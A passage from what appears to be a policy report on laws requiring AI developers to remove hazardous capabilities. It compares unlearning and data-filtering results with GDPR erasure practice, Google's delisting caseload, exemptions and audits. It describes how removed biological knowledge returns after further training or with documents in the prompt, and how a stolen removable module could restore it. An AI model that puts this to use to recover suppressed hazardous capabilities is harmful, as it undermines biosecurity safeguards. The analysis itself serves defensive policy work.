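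Roland and colleagues extended the idea to separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering when all the training text was labelled. When half the labels were missing, the filtered model could predict text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training, while the modular model matched one 60 per cent of the way through. Some of this remaining ability comes from general language skills, which help a model predict text on any subject.

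Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject in their retraining test, a small fraction of the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland's group also does not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Both methods have to be in place before training begins, but Jin and colleagues designed REX for models that already exist. It works on models built from many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given word. REX copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, then trains the copies on hazardous text while training the originals on general text. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

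REX lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score to 32.4 per cent. The score rose to 42.8 per cent after 250 million tokens of ordinary training, while the RMU model's score reached 78.3 per cent after the same training. REX also worked on two other open-weight models.

This is the best recent evidence that a developer could meet a removal duty without starting again, but it has an important limit. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer keeps the removable experts attached during later training and deletes them just before release, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that returns during that training. Someone who downloads the finished model and trains it on hazardous text would be doing so without those experts, which is a harder test of whether the capability stays out.

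*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. The model refuses hazardous questions unless the developer's own system adds a special marker, which ordinary users cannot send. Like other forms of suppression, this would not satisfy a duty to remove a capability, and it offers little protection once the weights are public.

### What legitimate science loses

Medicine and weapons research share a vocabulary and many techniques. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model therefore processes a harmful request and its legitimate counterpart in much the same way through its early and middle layers, and separates them mainly in the later ones. Standard methods for preserving useful knowledge during unlearning protect distant subjects such as trivia or common programming tasks, but not the legitimate work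 closest to the harmful capability.

The usual measures of damage can miss this. Jin and colleagues report that REX changed the score on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, by less than three points. If every subject counts equally, a model could drop from 80 per cent to guessing in virology and lose only about one point overall. O'Brien and colleagues did check high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Their finding that harmless abilities survived therefore does not cover the fields most likely to be damaged.

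Chen and colleagues tested how filtering affected chemistry and biology. They found no significant loss with a moderate filter, but with a more aggressive one, most of the loss was in those two subjects. Filters also catch a great deal of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* found 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it marked were hazardous, which means it would mark about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones.

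The results on single tokens suggest that better filters can reduce this waste, but they cannot help where the same sentence teaches both vaccine design and its misuse. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method in such cases.

### Which legal wording developers could meet

The table sets four possible wordings against these results. None comes from an actual bill.

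| What the law requires | Could a developer comply now? |
|---|---|
| Train no new model on a listed set of documents | Largely, by filtering, though some copies and paraphrases would get through |
| Make the model indistinguishable from one trained without those documents | Only by retraining, or with an exact method set up before training |
| Keep the score on a named test below a limit, even after a stated amount of further training | Probably, for specialised knowledge in a new model; less certain for an existing one |
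| Remove the capability permanently | No |

A duty to exclude listed documents from training would be the easiest to follow, but it would not guarantee anything about what the model can do. A duty based on the standard definition of unlearning would have the same weakness and be much more expensive to meet. No model that can read a document and learn from further training could satisfy a permanent ban on the capability, so in practice such a ban would prohibit release.

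That leaves a limit on test scores as the most workable form of removal for published weights. It would also make phrases such as "easily be modified", which the Sanders and Casar bill uses in its definition of superintelligence, more specific. A regulator could ask for resistance to further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which O'Brien and colleagues have shown is achievable for a small model. It would also have to test the model with documents in the prompt, or openly accept that weakness.

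The limit should be an absolute score. Anthropic's drop of 2.9 percentage points would have satisfied a law that required a one-third reduction in hazardous knowledge. The law would also need a minimum score for neighbouring subjects, including virology, or developers could comply by making their models useless to biologists. Xu and colleagues propose similar criteria for judging unlearning in general, with a maximum for how much of the target remains, a minimum for useful performance and a limit on other changes.

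For models already in use, the law could tie the deadline for removing a capability to the next training run. Liu suggests this for erasure requests, which a company could collect and carry out together when it retrains. Companies already treat deleted records in backups in much the same way. A model with a dangerous capability would stay available until its replacement was ready, so the developer would have to rely on output filters until then.

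## Who decides what must go, and how many decisions that takes

Whether a law lists forbidden documents or limits a test score, someone must first decide which subjects are hazardous and what each one covers. European erasure law leaves the equivalent decision to the organisation that receives the request. Google has therefore had to make millions of separate judgements about links.

### Google's caseload

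Google opened its request form at the end of May 2014. By February 2025, it had received 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 links, an average of about 3,100 requests and 12,200 links a week. The EDPB's survey showed that few other organisations have had comparable experience.

Google received about 124,000 requests in 2018 and 177,000 in 2024, an increase of 43 per cent. The 2024 requests covered about 814,000 links, or about 3,100 per working day.

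By February 2025 Google had decided on 5,905,729 links and delisted 51.3 per cent of them. Another 903,505 were waiting for a review or for more information. That is more than a year's worth of links at the 2024 rate, but slow reviewing probably doesn't explain all of it, because Google's reviewers took a median of six days per link in the late 2010s. Many of these links may come from requests where people never sent the information Google asked for.

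If Google had decided 1 per cent of these links wrongly, it would have made about 59,000 mistakes. Some would leave a person linked to an old story, and others would hide a page that the public had good reason to find. The 1 per cent is an assumption, as Google has not published an error rate.

More recent figures from Poland suggest how much the caseload depends on publicity. Poles asked Google to delist 1,159 links in July 2026 and 2,056 in September, according to Spider's Web's *Polacy wymazują się z Google'a. Niespodziewany "efekt Brzoski"* (2026). A market researcher attributed the rise to campaigns against deepfakes, including one by the businessman Rafał Brzoska, although Brzoska's main target was Meta. The total for the year so far was 16,100 links, compared with about 23,400 in all of 2025. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) gives 24,200 for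 2025, but describes the figure as requests rather than links. Both outlets took their figures from the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*.

### How a company became the first judge

The Court of Justice of the European Union had classed search engines as controllers, so Google had to use its own staff and money to weigh each person's privacy against the public's interest in finding a page.

Google had little guidance at first, and more than 27,000 requests arrived in the first few days. It appointed an advisory council of academics, media figures, data protection officials and others to suggest criteria for difficult cases. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that the EDPB later replaced, issued its guidelines in November 2014. By then Google had received about 170,000 requests.

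The fullest account of how Google handled delisting requests comes from its own employees. In *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019) analysed 3.2 million links that about 503,000 requesters had submitted by the end of May 2019. Google took a median of 85 days to decide on requests made in the first two months, because reviewers were still working out what counted as inadequate or irrelevant.

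The requester has to prove their identity, list the exact links and explain briefly how each one relates to them. At least one person then reviews the request, and Bertram and colleagues state that no part of the decision is automated. Reviewers consider four things:

1. whether the request is valid, with usable links and a requester connected to a country where the right applies
2. who the requester is, since a politician has a weaker claim than a child
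3. what the page contains, including how private it is and whether the person agreed to publication
4. where the information comes from, such as a government register, a newspaper or a blog

From January 2016, reviewers also recorded what each page contained. The table covers links submitted between then and May 2019, except those that people filed incorrectly.

| Content of the page | Share of requested links | Share of these that Google delisted |
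|---|---|---|
| Requester's name not on the page | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Address, contact details or personal images | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Health, sexuality, beliefs or ethnicity | 2.5% | 92.6% |
| Crime, including acquittals | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Requester's own posts | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Politics | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Other | 16.3% | 70.4% |

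A simple rule could settle most requests about home addresses, but Google's reviewers split almost evenly on pages about crime. In one case they delisted 150 links for a businessman convicted of benefit fraud, after he sent documents that appeared to confirm an acquittal. He later asked them to delist pages about a second conviction, for forging court documents about that acquittal. The reviewers then found that the documents he had sent were forged, and restored all the links. A court could have checked its own records, whereas Google initially had to rely on what he sent.

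Experienced requesters also did better. The 1,000 most active, mostly law firms and reputation managers, submitted 16.3 per cent of the links but obtained 23.4 per cent of the delistings, which implies that Google granted about 64 per cent of their links and 41 per cent of everyone else's. These frequent requesters may have chosen stronger cases or known how to present them. About a quarter of all requests filed after reviewers began keeping these records failed because of mistakes by the requester, such as an incomplete web address.

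This concentration seems to have lasted. Google now reports that 1 per cent of requesters account for about 20 per cent of the links, or 1.4 million. It dates the figure to January 2018, but the figure is probably more recent, because 1.4 million is a fifth of the 2025 total and more than half of the links Google had received by January 2018.

### What an appeal costs

A person whose request Google refuses can complain to a data protection authority free of charge, though they may wait a long time for an answer. Going to court is faster in some countries but usually requires a lawyer. If the person complains to the authority, Google must defend its refusal to an official. Google faces such complaints only when it refuses a request. Under the GDPR, the right to complain belongs to the person whose data are at stake, so a newspaper that loses a link cannot use this route.

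Few people appealed in the first year. Vice reported that by May 2015 the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, had received 183 complaints and had agreed with Google in three-quarters of them. Google had by then received about 250,000 requests from all countries. If the UK accounted for the same share of requests as of links, which Sophos News put at 13.5 per cent, there was roughly one complaint for every 180 British requests. The authority disagreed with Google in about 46 cases, but we cannot use those to estimate how often Google was wrong, because people who complain are not a random sample of those who made requests.

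Google has refused to remove almost half of the links it has ruled on, even though only refusals lead to complaints, which gives it a reason to grant nearly every request. One likely reason for the refusals is commercial, since missing pages make a search engine less useful. An AI developer has less to lose by leaving obscure virology papers out of a model's training data, so Google's restraint is weak evidence that developers would avoid removing too much.

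In October 2026 the Tribunale di Milano, Milan's court of first instance, ruled for members of Algopolio, a digital rights association, in a case about how Google refuses erasure requests. It found that Google's overly standardised, automated responses did not comply with the GDPR's articles on erasure and objection, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. The court ordered Google to let people attach supporting documents and to give understandable reasons specific to each case. D'Enrico (2026), in *Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*, reports a deadline of 15 November and a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay.

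Google said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026), it said that dedicated teams meticulously examine each case. That could be true even if the replies are standardised, since a person can send a form letter after making a careful decision. But the recipient can't tell whether the decision was careful, and without specific reasons can't easily judge whether an appeal is worth making.

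### What outsiders could see

On 14 May 2015, a year after the Google Spain ruling, 80 scholars published an open letter to Google, organised by Ellen Goodman of Rutgers University and Julia Powles of the University of Cambridge. According to Governance Across Borders (2015), a blog to which one of the signatories contributed, they wanted aggregate data on how Google was responding to requests, and did not ask it to identify anyone. They argued that the public should be able to learn how platforms use their power over information, and that the results would influence privacy policy well beyond Europe. They complained that the "vast majority" of Google's decisions "face no public scrutiny", as quoted in ITPro's *Google ‘must open up over right to be forgotten’*.

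In July 2015 *The Guardian* found a breakdown of requests by type in the source code of archived versions of Google's transparency report. According to Sophos News (2015), it covered 218,320 requests up to 23 March 2015, of which Google had granted 101,461. Google classed all but 1,892 of those as "private or personal information". The others concerned serious crime (728), politics (534), public figures (454) and child protection (176). Google confirmed that the data was genuine.

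More than 95 per cent of requests came from ordinary people asking about personal information. Google's public examples had given a different impression. CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from everyday folk, leaked data shows* pointed out that they included former politicians who wanted criticism removed and violent criminals who wanted articles about their crimes deleted.

The hidden categories may have misled in the other direction, by understating how many requests involved crime. Serious crime made up less than 1 per cent of successful requests in the 2015 data, but in the later study, crime and professional wrongdoing accounted for 17 per cent of the links people asked about. The two figures count different things over different periods, but the broad "private or personal" label probably included many lesser convictions. Whoever chooses the categories has much influence over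 how the public understands the decisions.

Google's reviewers began labelling links in January 2016, and the company later added the results to its public report, as it explains in *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report*. The study by Bertram and colleagues greatly extended this, but it is still a company's account of its own decisions, since all its authors worked for Google. They acknowledge that they could not publish the links or the reasons for each verdict without exposing the people involved, so nobody outside the company can re-judge a sample of the decisions. Reviewers classed the sites behind half of the links as "miscellaneous".

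Outsiders also depend on Google to find its own mistakes. In December 2019, Google found a calculation error and cut its total by 65,063 links, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. Van der Sar found in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that Google's separate report on copyright removals has shown the same total since early May 2026, although the underlying data has grown by 3.4 billion links.

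Google grants a larger share of requests than it used to. It had agreed to remove 43.4 per cent of links by early 2018, according to Fortune (2018), and 44.5 per cent by May 2019, according to Bertram and colleagues' data. The overall rate had reached 51.3 per cent by 2025, so Google must have delisted nearly 60 per cent of the links it decided on between those last two dates. Its reviewers may have become more generous, or people may have sent in stronger cases, but the published totals don't show which.

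### Fewer decisions, with more depending on each

A removal mandate would produce a much smaller caseload than Google's. Suppose a law covered ten hazardous subjects and ten developers, each releasing four models a year. Deciding separately how each subject applied to each model would take 400 decisions a year. In 2024, Google received requests to remove that many links about every four hours. If one body decided what all developers had to remove, there would be only ten main decisions, one for each subject, plus revisions.

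But a filter would apply each of those decisions automatically to an enormous amount of text. For example, O'Brien and colleagues applied one list of terms to more than 400 million documents, too many for people to read. Google would take about 490 years to receive that many links at the 2024 rate. If the filter misjudged 1 per cent of the documents, it would make more than 4 million mistakes.

Most of those mistakes would matter less than Google's, because a model can usually learn the contents of a wrongly discarded biology paper from other papers, whereas a wrongly refused request harms the person who made it. A mistake in the list of terms is much more serious. If the list omits a dangerous technique, every document about it may get through, and if it includes a common vaccine method, the model may learn little about that method from any source.

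Someone who asks for delisting can also notice a mistake by searching for their own name afterwards. Removing dangerous capabilities would involve no such requester, so the body that decides what must be removed would have to look for its own mistakes by testing models and asking specialists, instead of waiting for complaints.

### A regulator's list, a developer's threshold or an expert panel

Google's experience included a version of each option. Its reviewers set the first standards, a panel it had chosen advised on hard cases, and regulators then published criteria. The comparison with AI below is an inference from that experience.

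A regulator could publish a list of hazardous subjects before the duty took effect, which would spare developers the uncertainty Google faced in 2014. Every developer would follow the same list, and anyone with legal standing could challenge it in court. The United States already keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to possess, and officials review it at least every two years. Hazardous knowledge is harder to list than organisms, because the same growth technique may be routine for one bacterium and dangerous for another. AI also changes a lot in two years, and officials could add subjects for political reasons.

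Developers could set their own thresholds, as they largely do now. They know their models best and can respond within days to a worrying test result. But while Google applied one standard to a very large share of European searches, ten developers might disagree about whether the same virology paper is acceptable, and a person seeking dangerous help would choose the most permissive model. Competition would push developers towards narrow definitions and large fines would push them towards broad ones, neither of which has much to do with how dangerous a subject is. GovAI's finding that officials struggle to compare providers' biological evaluations suggests that differing standards are already a problem.

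An expert panel would know more than most regulators and have less commercial interest than developers, but its members could still disagree about a single paper. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that two journals leave out key details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it supported publishing both papers in full, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6. Panellists may also have their own interests, since those who best understand dangerous virology often work in the field. Google's council had a different weakness, because the company chose its members and kept the decisions for itself.

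A legislature could name the broad subjects that developers must remove, such as making pathogens more transmissible. A panel could then define the boundary of each, with examples on either side, and a regulator could adopt it and defend it in court. Developers would choose the search terms and classifiers, because these depend on their data. This division would put the hardest judgements with people who have the relevant knowledge, and make an official answerable for them. It would be slower than leaving everything to developers, so the regulator would need a power to add subjects provisionally in an emergency.

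Such a law could also correct two faults in the delisting system. It could require written reasons for each boundary, so that nobody has to sue for them as Algopolio's members did. And it could give universities and medical researchers standing to challenge a boundary as too broad, which publishers lack under the GDPR.

Openness would be harder to arrange. Google cannot publish the links it hides without undoing the benefit to the people who asked. An attacker could also use a detailed list of excluded techniques to work out what to teach a model. A regulator could publish the subjects, the reasons and the number of documents that developers removed, but let only vetted specialists see the exact terms. Other researchers would then have the kind of aggregate data that the 80 scholars requested in 2015, but they still could not judge individual decisions.

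## Exemptions and how they were used

Some people have good reasons to use the knowledge that a removal mandate would take out of AI models. A vaccine laboratory may need to know what makes a virus spread, and a tester may need the original model to judge what the removal achieved. Erasure law already has exemptions for cases like these. Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets controllers refuse erasure on five grounds.

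### The five exceptions in real cases

*One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest* (Mantelero, 2026) covers 551 decisions on erasure that European authorities had reached in cross-border cases by January 2026. Most concerned minor matters, such as marketing emails and unused accounts. When authorities accepted a company's refusal to erase data, it was mainly because a national law required the company to keep records for a minimum period.

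The best-known exception protects freedom of expression and information. In a 2023 Irish case, a person who had served a 30-year prison sentence from 1993 asked for the removal of more than 100 links about it. The request ended up covering only twelve links because of the public interest in the information.

Another exception covers legal obligations and public tasks. Miviludes, a French government body that monitors cults, warned in its 2010 annual report about training in unconventional therapies and cited one provider's courses. The provider asked for erasure, but France's highest administrative court ruled in 2023 that the report was part of the body's task of informing the public. Danish decisions have stopped companies from applying this exception too broadly. The two years Danish customers had to complain about faulty goods did not justify keeping their online accounts open, because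 they could complain by email or telephone.

The public health exception had an odder result in the Netherlands. A woman's doctor referred her to GGNet, a mental health organisation, but after an initial interview she decided against treatment. GGNet deleted her file when she asked, but kept a note of the request. According to Privacy-Web, that note is itself sensitive data. In August 2025 the Dutch Council of State let GGNet keep the note, reasoning that the public interest in health includes managing mental health services and holding them to account.

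A clear decision on the exception for archiving, research and statistics is harder to find. In the closest recent dispute, a Belgian man asked the Diocese of Ghent to delete every reference to him, including the record of his childhood baptism. The diocese crossed out his details but left them legible, and Belgium's data protection authority ordered it to erase them. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), where Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the judges, gave an opinion in October 2026.

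Advocate General Medina's approach would require the Church to show compelling grounds for keeping a person's entry in the baptismal register after they object, according to the CJEU's summary, *Abogada General Medina* (2026). Administering the sacraments correctly can be such a ground, but a national court must weigh it against the person's rights in each case. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* that crossing out an entry does not erase it if it is still legible. The European bishops' commission has published a reply that also covers archival and historical purposes, according to fxneumann (2026) in *Löschen aus dem Taufbuch*. The judges are expected to rule in 2027, according to InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026). France and Italy have let the Church keep such entries if it adds a note that the person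 has left.

The last exception is for legal claims. A Czech decision allowed a company to keep order records while buyers could still bring claims or officials could inspect the company. But in January 2025 a German appeal court ruled against an internet platform that had kept data about a user's suspected breach of its rules. Hackers had posted the material behind the suspected breach, and the court held that an abstract possibility of future lawsuits did not justify keeping the data once the incident was over.

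The EDPB found that controllers either rarely refuse erasure requests or refuse more than half of them, and that some apply exceptions automatically instead of examining each case. But authorities that took enforcement action found the refusals justified overall, and the EDPB suspects that an exception usually applies to the controllers that refuse often.

### Sensitive data and criminal records

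The CJEU developed the exception for freedom of information in two judgments about Google. The earlier one, *GC and Others*, published as the CJEU's *Case C-136/17* (2019), concerned four people in France whose requests Google had refused:

- a former election candidate who wanted to hide a satirical photomontage about an intimate relationship with the mayor she had worked for
- a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology who wanted to hide an article that mentioned him in connection with a member's suicide
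- a man who wanted to hide articles about an investigation into party funding, which had since ended without a case against him
- a man who wanted to hide two reports of the hearing that sentenced him to seven years in prison for sexually assaulting children

The law gives extra protection to data about sex life, beliefs and criminal proceedings. The Court held that this protection applies to search engines, but only once someone asks them to remove a link, so Google did not have to check its index in advance. Google must in principle grant such a request unless the link is "strictly necessary" to protect the freedom of information of people who might search for the name. It may also refuse if the person clearly made the information public, although that person can still object because of their particular situation.

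The judgment made it harder for Google to refuse requests to remove links to sensitive data, because such a link must be strictly necessary, while a link to ordinary data need only be necessary. In criminal cases, it also gave Google's reviewers many factors to weigh, including the seriousness of the offence, how the case ended, how much time has passed, the person's past conduct and role in public life, and the effect of publication on them.

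Even if the link can stay, Google must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position. For the man in the funding investigation, a page reporting that the case against him had ended would have to come first.

### Who has to prove that a page is wrong

In *TU and RE v Google*, two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to articles that criticised the group's investment model, saying the articles contained false claims. They also asked Google to remove their photographs from image results. Google replied that it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

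The Court placed the burden on the requester to prove that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate, as the CJEU's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) explains. Requesters only have to provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and do not need to win a case against the publisher first. If they succeed, freedom of expression no longer counts in favour of keeping the link.

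Google must consider that evidence but does not have to investigate. If the evidence does not make the error obvious, Google can keep the link, and the person can take the matter to a data protection authority or a court. Google must warn users about any such proceedings it knows of. It must also judge thumbnails in image results separately, without relying on the context of the original page.

A removal mandate would raise a similar question about who must prove that an applicant qualifies for an exemption. By analogy with *TU and RE*, applicants would have to supply the evidence, since a laboratory can prove its registration and purpose more easily than a developer can discover them. But while Google leaves a link up when it is unsure, a developer that is unsure about someone seeking help with pathogens should refuse until an official has checked. The developer could not take back an answer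 the way Google could restore links it had delisted because of forged documents.

### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also require companies to keep data in circumstances that no erasure statute anticipated. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The *Times* and other newspapers argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence that users had obtained their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

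OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed not to store their data. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. It still had to retain the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from accounts the newspapers had identified.

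The order was hard to reconcile with Article 17(3). The exception for legal obligations covers only the law of the EU and its member states, so an American judge's order does not qualify. The exception for legal claims fits better, but OpenAI would have had to argue that it needed an enormous number of unrelated conversations for one copyright dispute. The German ruling on the internet platform suggests that a European court might have doubted this, although the lawsuit in that ruling was hypothetical, whereas the *Times* had already sued OpenAI.

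A removal mandate could lead to the same conflict. Suppose a model helps someone carry out an attack, and the victims sue the developer. The court may want the original weights as evidence, while the regulator wants the capability removed. A statute could allow one sealed copy of the weights until the case ends. Otherwise, a judge might have to improvise a rule, which could be much broader than legislators would have chosen.

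### Who would need the capability

The groups with the best case for an exemption do not all need the same thing. The entries in the table are inferred from the kinds of work these groups do.

| Group | Why it might need the capability | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and medical researchers | They study pathogens that an attacker might also use | Access to one subject on the developer's servers, or a filtered model with a restricted database |
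| Defence researchers | They prepare for attacks by working out how someone might carry them out | Access on a closed government network |
| Security testers | They look for the same software flaws as attackers | Access on the developer's servers, with identity checks |
| Evaluators | They measure what the removal changed | Temporary access to the model before and after |
| Armed forces and intelligence agencies | They may want to use the capability themselves | Possibly nothing less than the full model |

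The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 exempts defensive research by allowing work with dangerous agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large weapons programme, partly disguised as civilian pharmaceutical research. Outsiders have difficulty checking the purpose of research, and an exemption for defensive uses of AI would have the same weakness. If the model were hosted, its operator would at least have a record of what users asked.

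The case for exempting security testers is strong, but the group is very large because anyone who writes software may have reason to look for flaws in it. If only big companies qualified, volunteers who maintain widely used free software could lose access to tools that attackers might obtain elsewhere. Security leaders made a similar objection when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026.

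Evaluators need an unmodified model for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues had one, but OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did not include one. If a developer filters the data before training, a model trained on the unfiltered data may never exist. A law that required this comparison would have to let the developer build a more dangerous model, perhaps a small one, solely to test it.

### What programmes and laws provide

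Developers already make exceptions for approved users. When Anthropic introduced stricter biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it arranged to exempt vetted customers with legitimate scientific uses from some of its filters. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it announced a less restricted version for trusted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. In February 2026, OpenAI began a programme for security work in which users can verify their identity to get fuller access. These programmes relax safeguards for some users without requiring the developer to remove the knowledge from the version everyone else uses.

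GovAI's priorities include evaluating biological risks from these trusted-access programmes, monitoring after release, and having a clear process for passing on worrying findings.

Governments have also made arrangements for their own use. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models that refuse less often when handling classified information, for use by American national security agencies. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development.

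The United Kingdom has dealt with a narrower problem, which is that testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images risks creating illegal images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. This exempts named bodies for a stated task, which is easier to supervise than a general exemption for research.

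The clearest exemptions in the American proposals, such as the one for universities in Anthropic's June framework, cover developers rather than users. A university could be exempt when it trains its own model but would gain no right to use another developer's restricted model. The SAFE AI Act draft would require tests even before internal use, so a full-capability version that a company keeps for its own staff could also come under supervision.

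### Whether exemptions decide how much is removed

Erasure law supports the prediction that exemptions would decide how much a mandate removes, but only for some capabilities. An organisation may refuse most erasure requests if it has many duties to keep records, but otherwise it has few grounds to refuse. The need for exemptions probably also varies between capabilities. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to digitally undress a real person in a photograph without consent, so an exemption for testers might be enough. Advanced work on dangerous pathogens involves more people, but many of them work at institutions that officials already know. For software security, an exemption for everyone with a good reason to use the capability could include a large share of a model's users.

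The wording of an exemption matters as well as the number of people. Article 17(3) applies only "to the extent that" the controller needs the data, so a controller can decide record by record what to keep. GGNet deleted the woman's file and kept one note. Mantelero cites French decisions that let a company keep some data in restricted storage but require it to delete the rest. A developer cannot divide a model's knowledge so precisely. If a law exempted "knowledge useful for vaccine research", developers could leave most of virology in every copy, including the public one. If it exempted vetted vaccine researchers instead, developers could remove that knowledge from the public copy and give the researchers a version that retains it.

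Anyone can download published weights, so a developer cannot use them to give a dangerous capability only to exempt researchers. Those researchers would need access to a separate version, even if the public version was open.

### The copy that remains

Someone would have to store that separate version, and anyone who stole its weights could run it anywhere. Erasure law has a milder form of this problem. The EDPB found that controllers with a lawful reason to keep data do not always restrict its use or separate it from their other systems, which leaves a risk of improper access.

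The risk of losing the weights rises with the number of sites that hold them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others. With twenty sites, the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent a year. Researchers who use the model on the developer's servers do not add sites, but armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably want copies on their own closed networks, which would add them.

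Removable modules, such as those that Roland and colleagues tested, could make theft easier if the developer published the rest of the model, as AE Studio proposes. A thief would then need to steal only the missing module, which would be a smaller file than the whole model and might restore the capability in a copy that anyone could download. The developer would therefore have to protect the module at least as carefully as it would a complete model.

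Authorised users can be dangerous too. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Vetting would not reliably exclude someone already in a trusted position, so a developer would also need to log what exempt users ask and limit what any one of them can do. A regulator could make these protections a condition of the exemption and withdraw the exemption after a breach, but withdrawing it would not recover stolen weights.

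## How anyone checks that removal took place

Someone who has had a link delisted can check that it is gone by searching for their own name. But Ana Ferreira cannot look inside the coffee wholesaler's database, so she has to take the company's word that it erased her record. Regulators often have to rely on an organisation's word too, because the easiest way to find out how it handles erasure is to ask.

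### The EDPB's 2025 survey

For the 2025 survey, the 32 data protection authorities agreed on one questionnaire, and each chose which controllers to send it to. According to the EDPB, they contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers, a response rate of about 10%.

Most of the controllers that did not reply were in a few countries. Four authorities that had sent the questionnaire very widely heard from between 0.6 and 14 per cent of the controllers they contacted, while the other authorities that were only gathering facts heard from at least 60 per cent. The authorities suggested reasons such as summer holidays and outdated addresses. They also suspected that some controllers had no procedure for erasure or feared that answering would lead to an investigation. If so, the results are probably too favourable, because the organisations with the worst practices had the most reason not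 to reply.

Nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 gathered facts. Every controller the nine contacted answered, but each authority examined only three to nine organisations, or about 80 at most in total. Some authorities asked for internal documents and compared them with the answers, but others relied on the answers alone. A few, including those in Finland and Bulgaria, let controllers reply anonymously, which rules out any follow-up.

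Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it as high. The authorities also found faults that a customer could not have noticed. Half of them raised concerns about backups, which many controllers left out of erasure or overwrote on the usual schedule. Several found controllers that had masked a record or replaced the name with a code and treated the result as anonymous, and a customer might have received the same confirmation as if the record had been deleted.

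Many controllers had also hardly used the procedures they described, since most had received no recent requests. Some could not say how many requests they had refused.

The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Some already use software that records each deletion. Such a record shows that the software deleted something, but not that every copy is gone. Other controllers send their own staff fake requests to see whether they follow the procedure.

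### Test requests to data brokers

Researchers have also sent fake requests from outside, mostly to data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California requires brokers to register with the state, which gives researchers a complete list to test.

*Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) reports that when researchers asked all 543 registered brokers for a copy of the data they held on a person, more than 40 per cent never replied, apparently in breach of California law.

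In late 2025, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues tested two other rights (*Let My Data Go*, 2026). A deletion request requires a broker to erase a person's data, while an opt-out only requires it to stop selling or sharing the data. They sent both requests to every registered broker, using one invented person for the deletions and another for the opt-outs. They did not use their own names because a quick web search would have revealed the study.

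Data brokers' response rates ranged from 30 to 86 per cent. Most seemed to comply, but a significant fraction did not. The last replies to deletion requests took about 60 days, compared with a standard limit of 45. Some brokers demanded proof of identity before accepting an opt-out, which California forbids.

The brokers presumably had no data on people who did not exist, so the correct reply to a deletion request was that there was nothing to delete. The study therefore measured whether brokers answered requests, and could not show whether they erased anything. In some earlier studies of apps and websites, researchers first entered an invented person's details so the company had something to find. Van Kempen and colleagues thought this would be very complicated with brokers, which do not deal directly with the public.

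Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked what brokers publish about the requests they receive. Only 9 per cent of 522 registered brokers met all the reporting duties, and 53 per cent published the number of deletion requests. The researchers also examined how a sample of 250 brokers let people submit requests, and found that 43 per cent made it impossible to use every right the law provides. They blame this partly on the law, which leaves each broker to decide how to comply.

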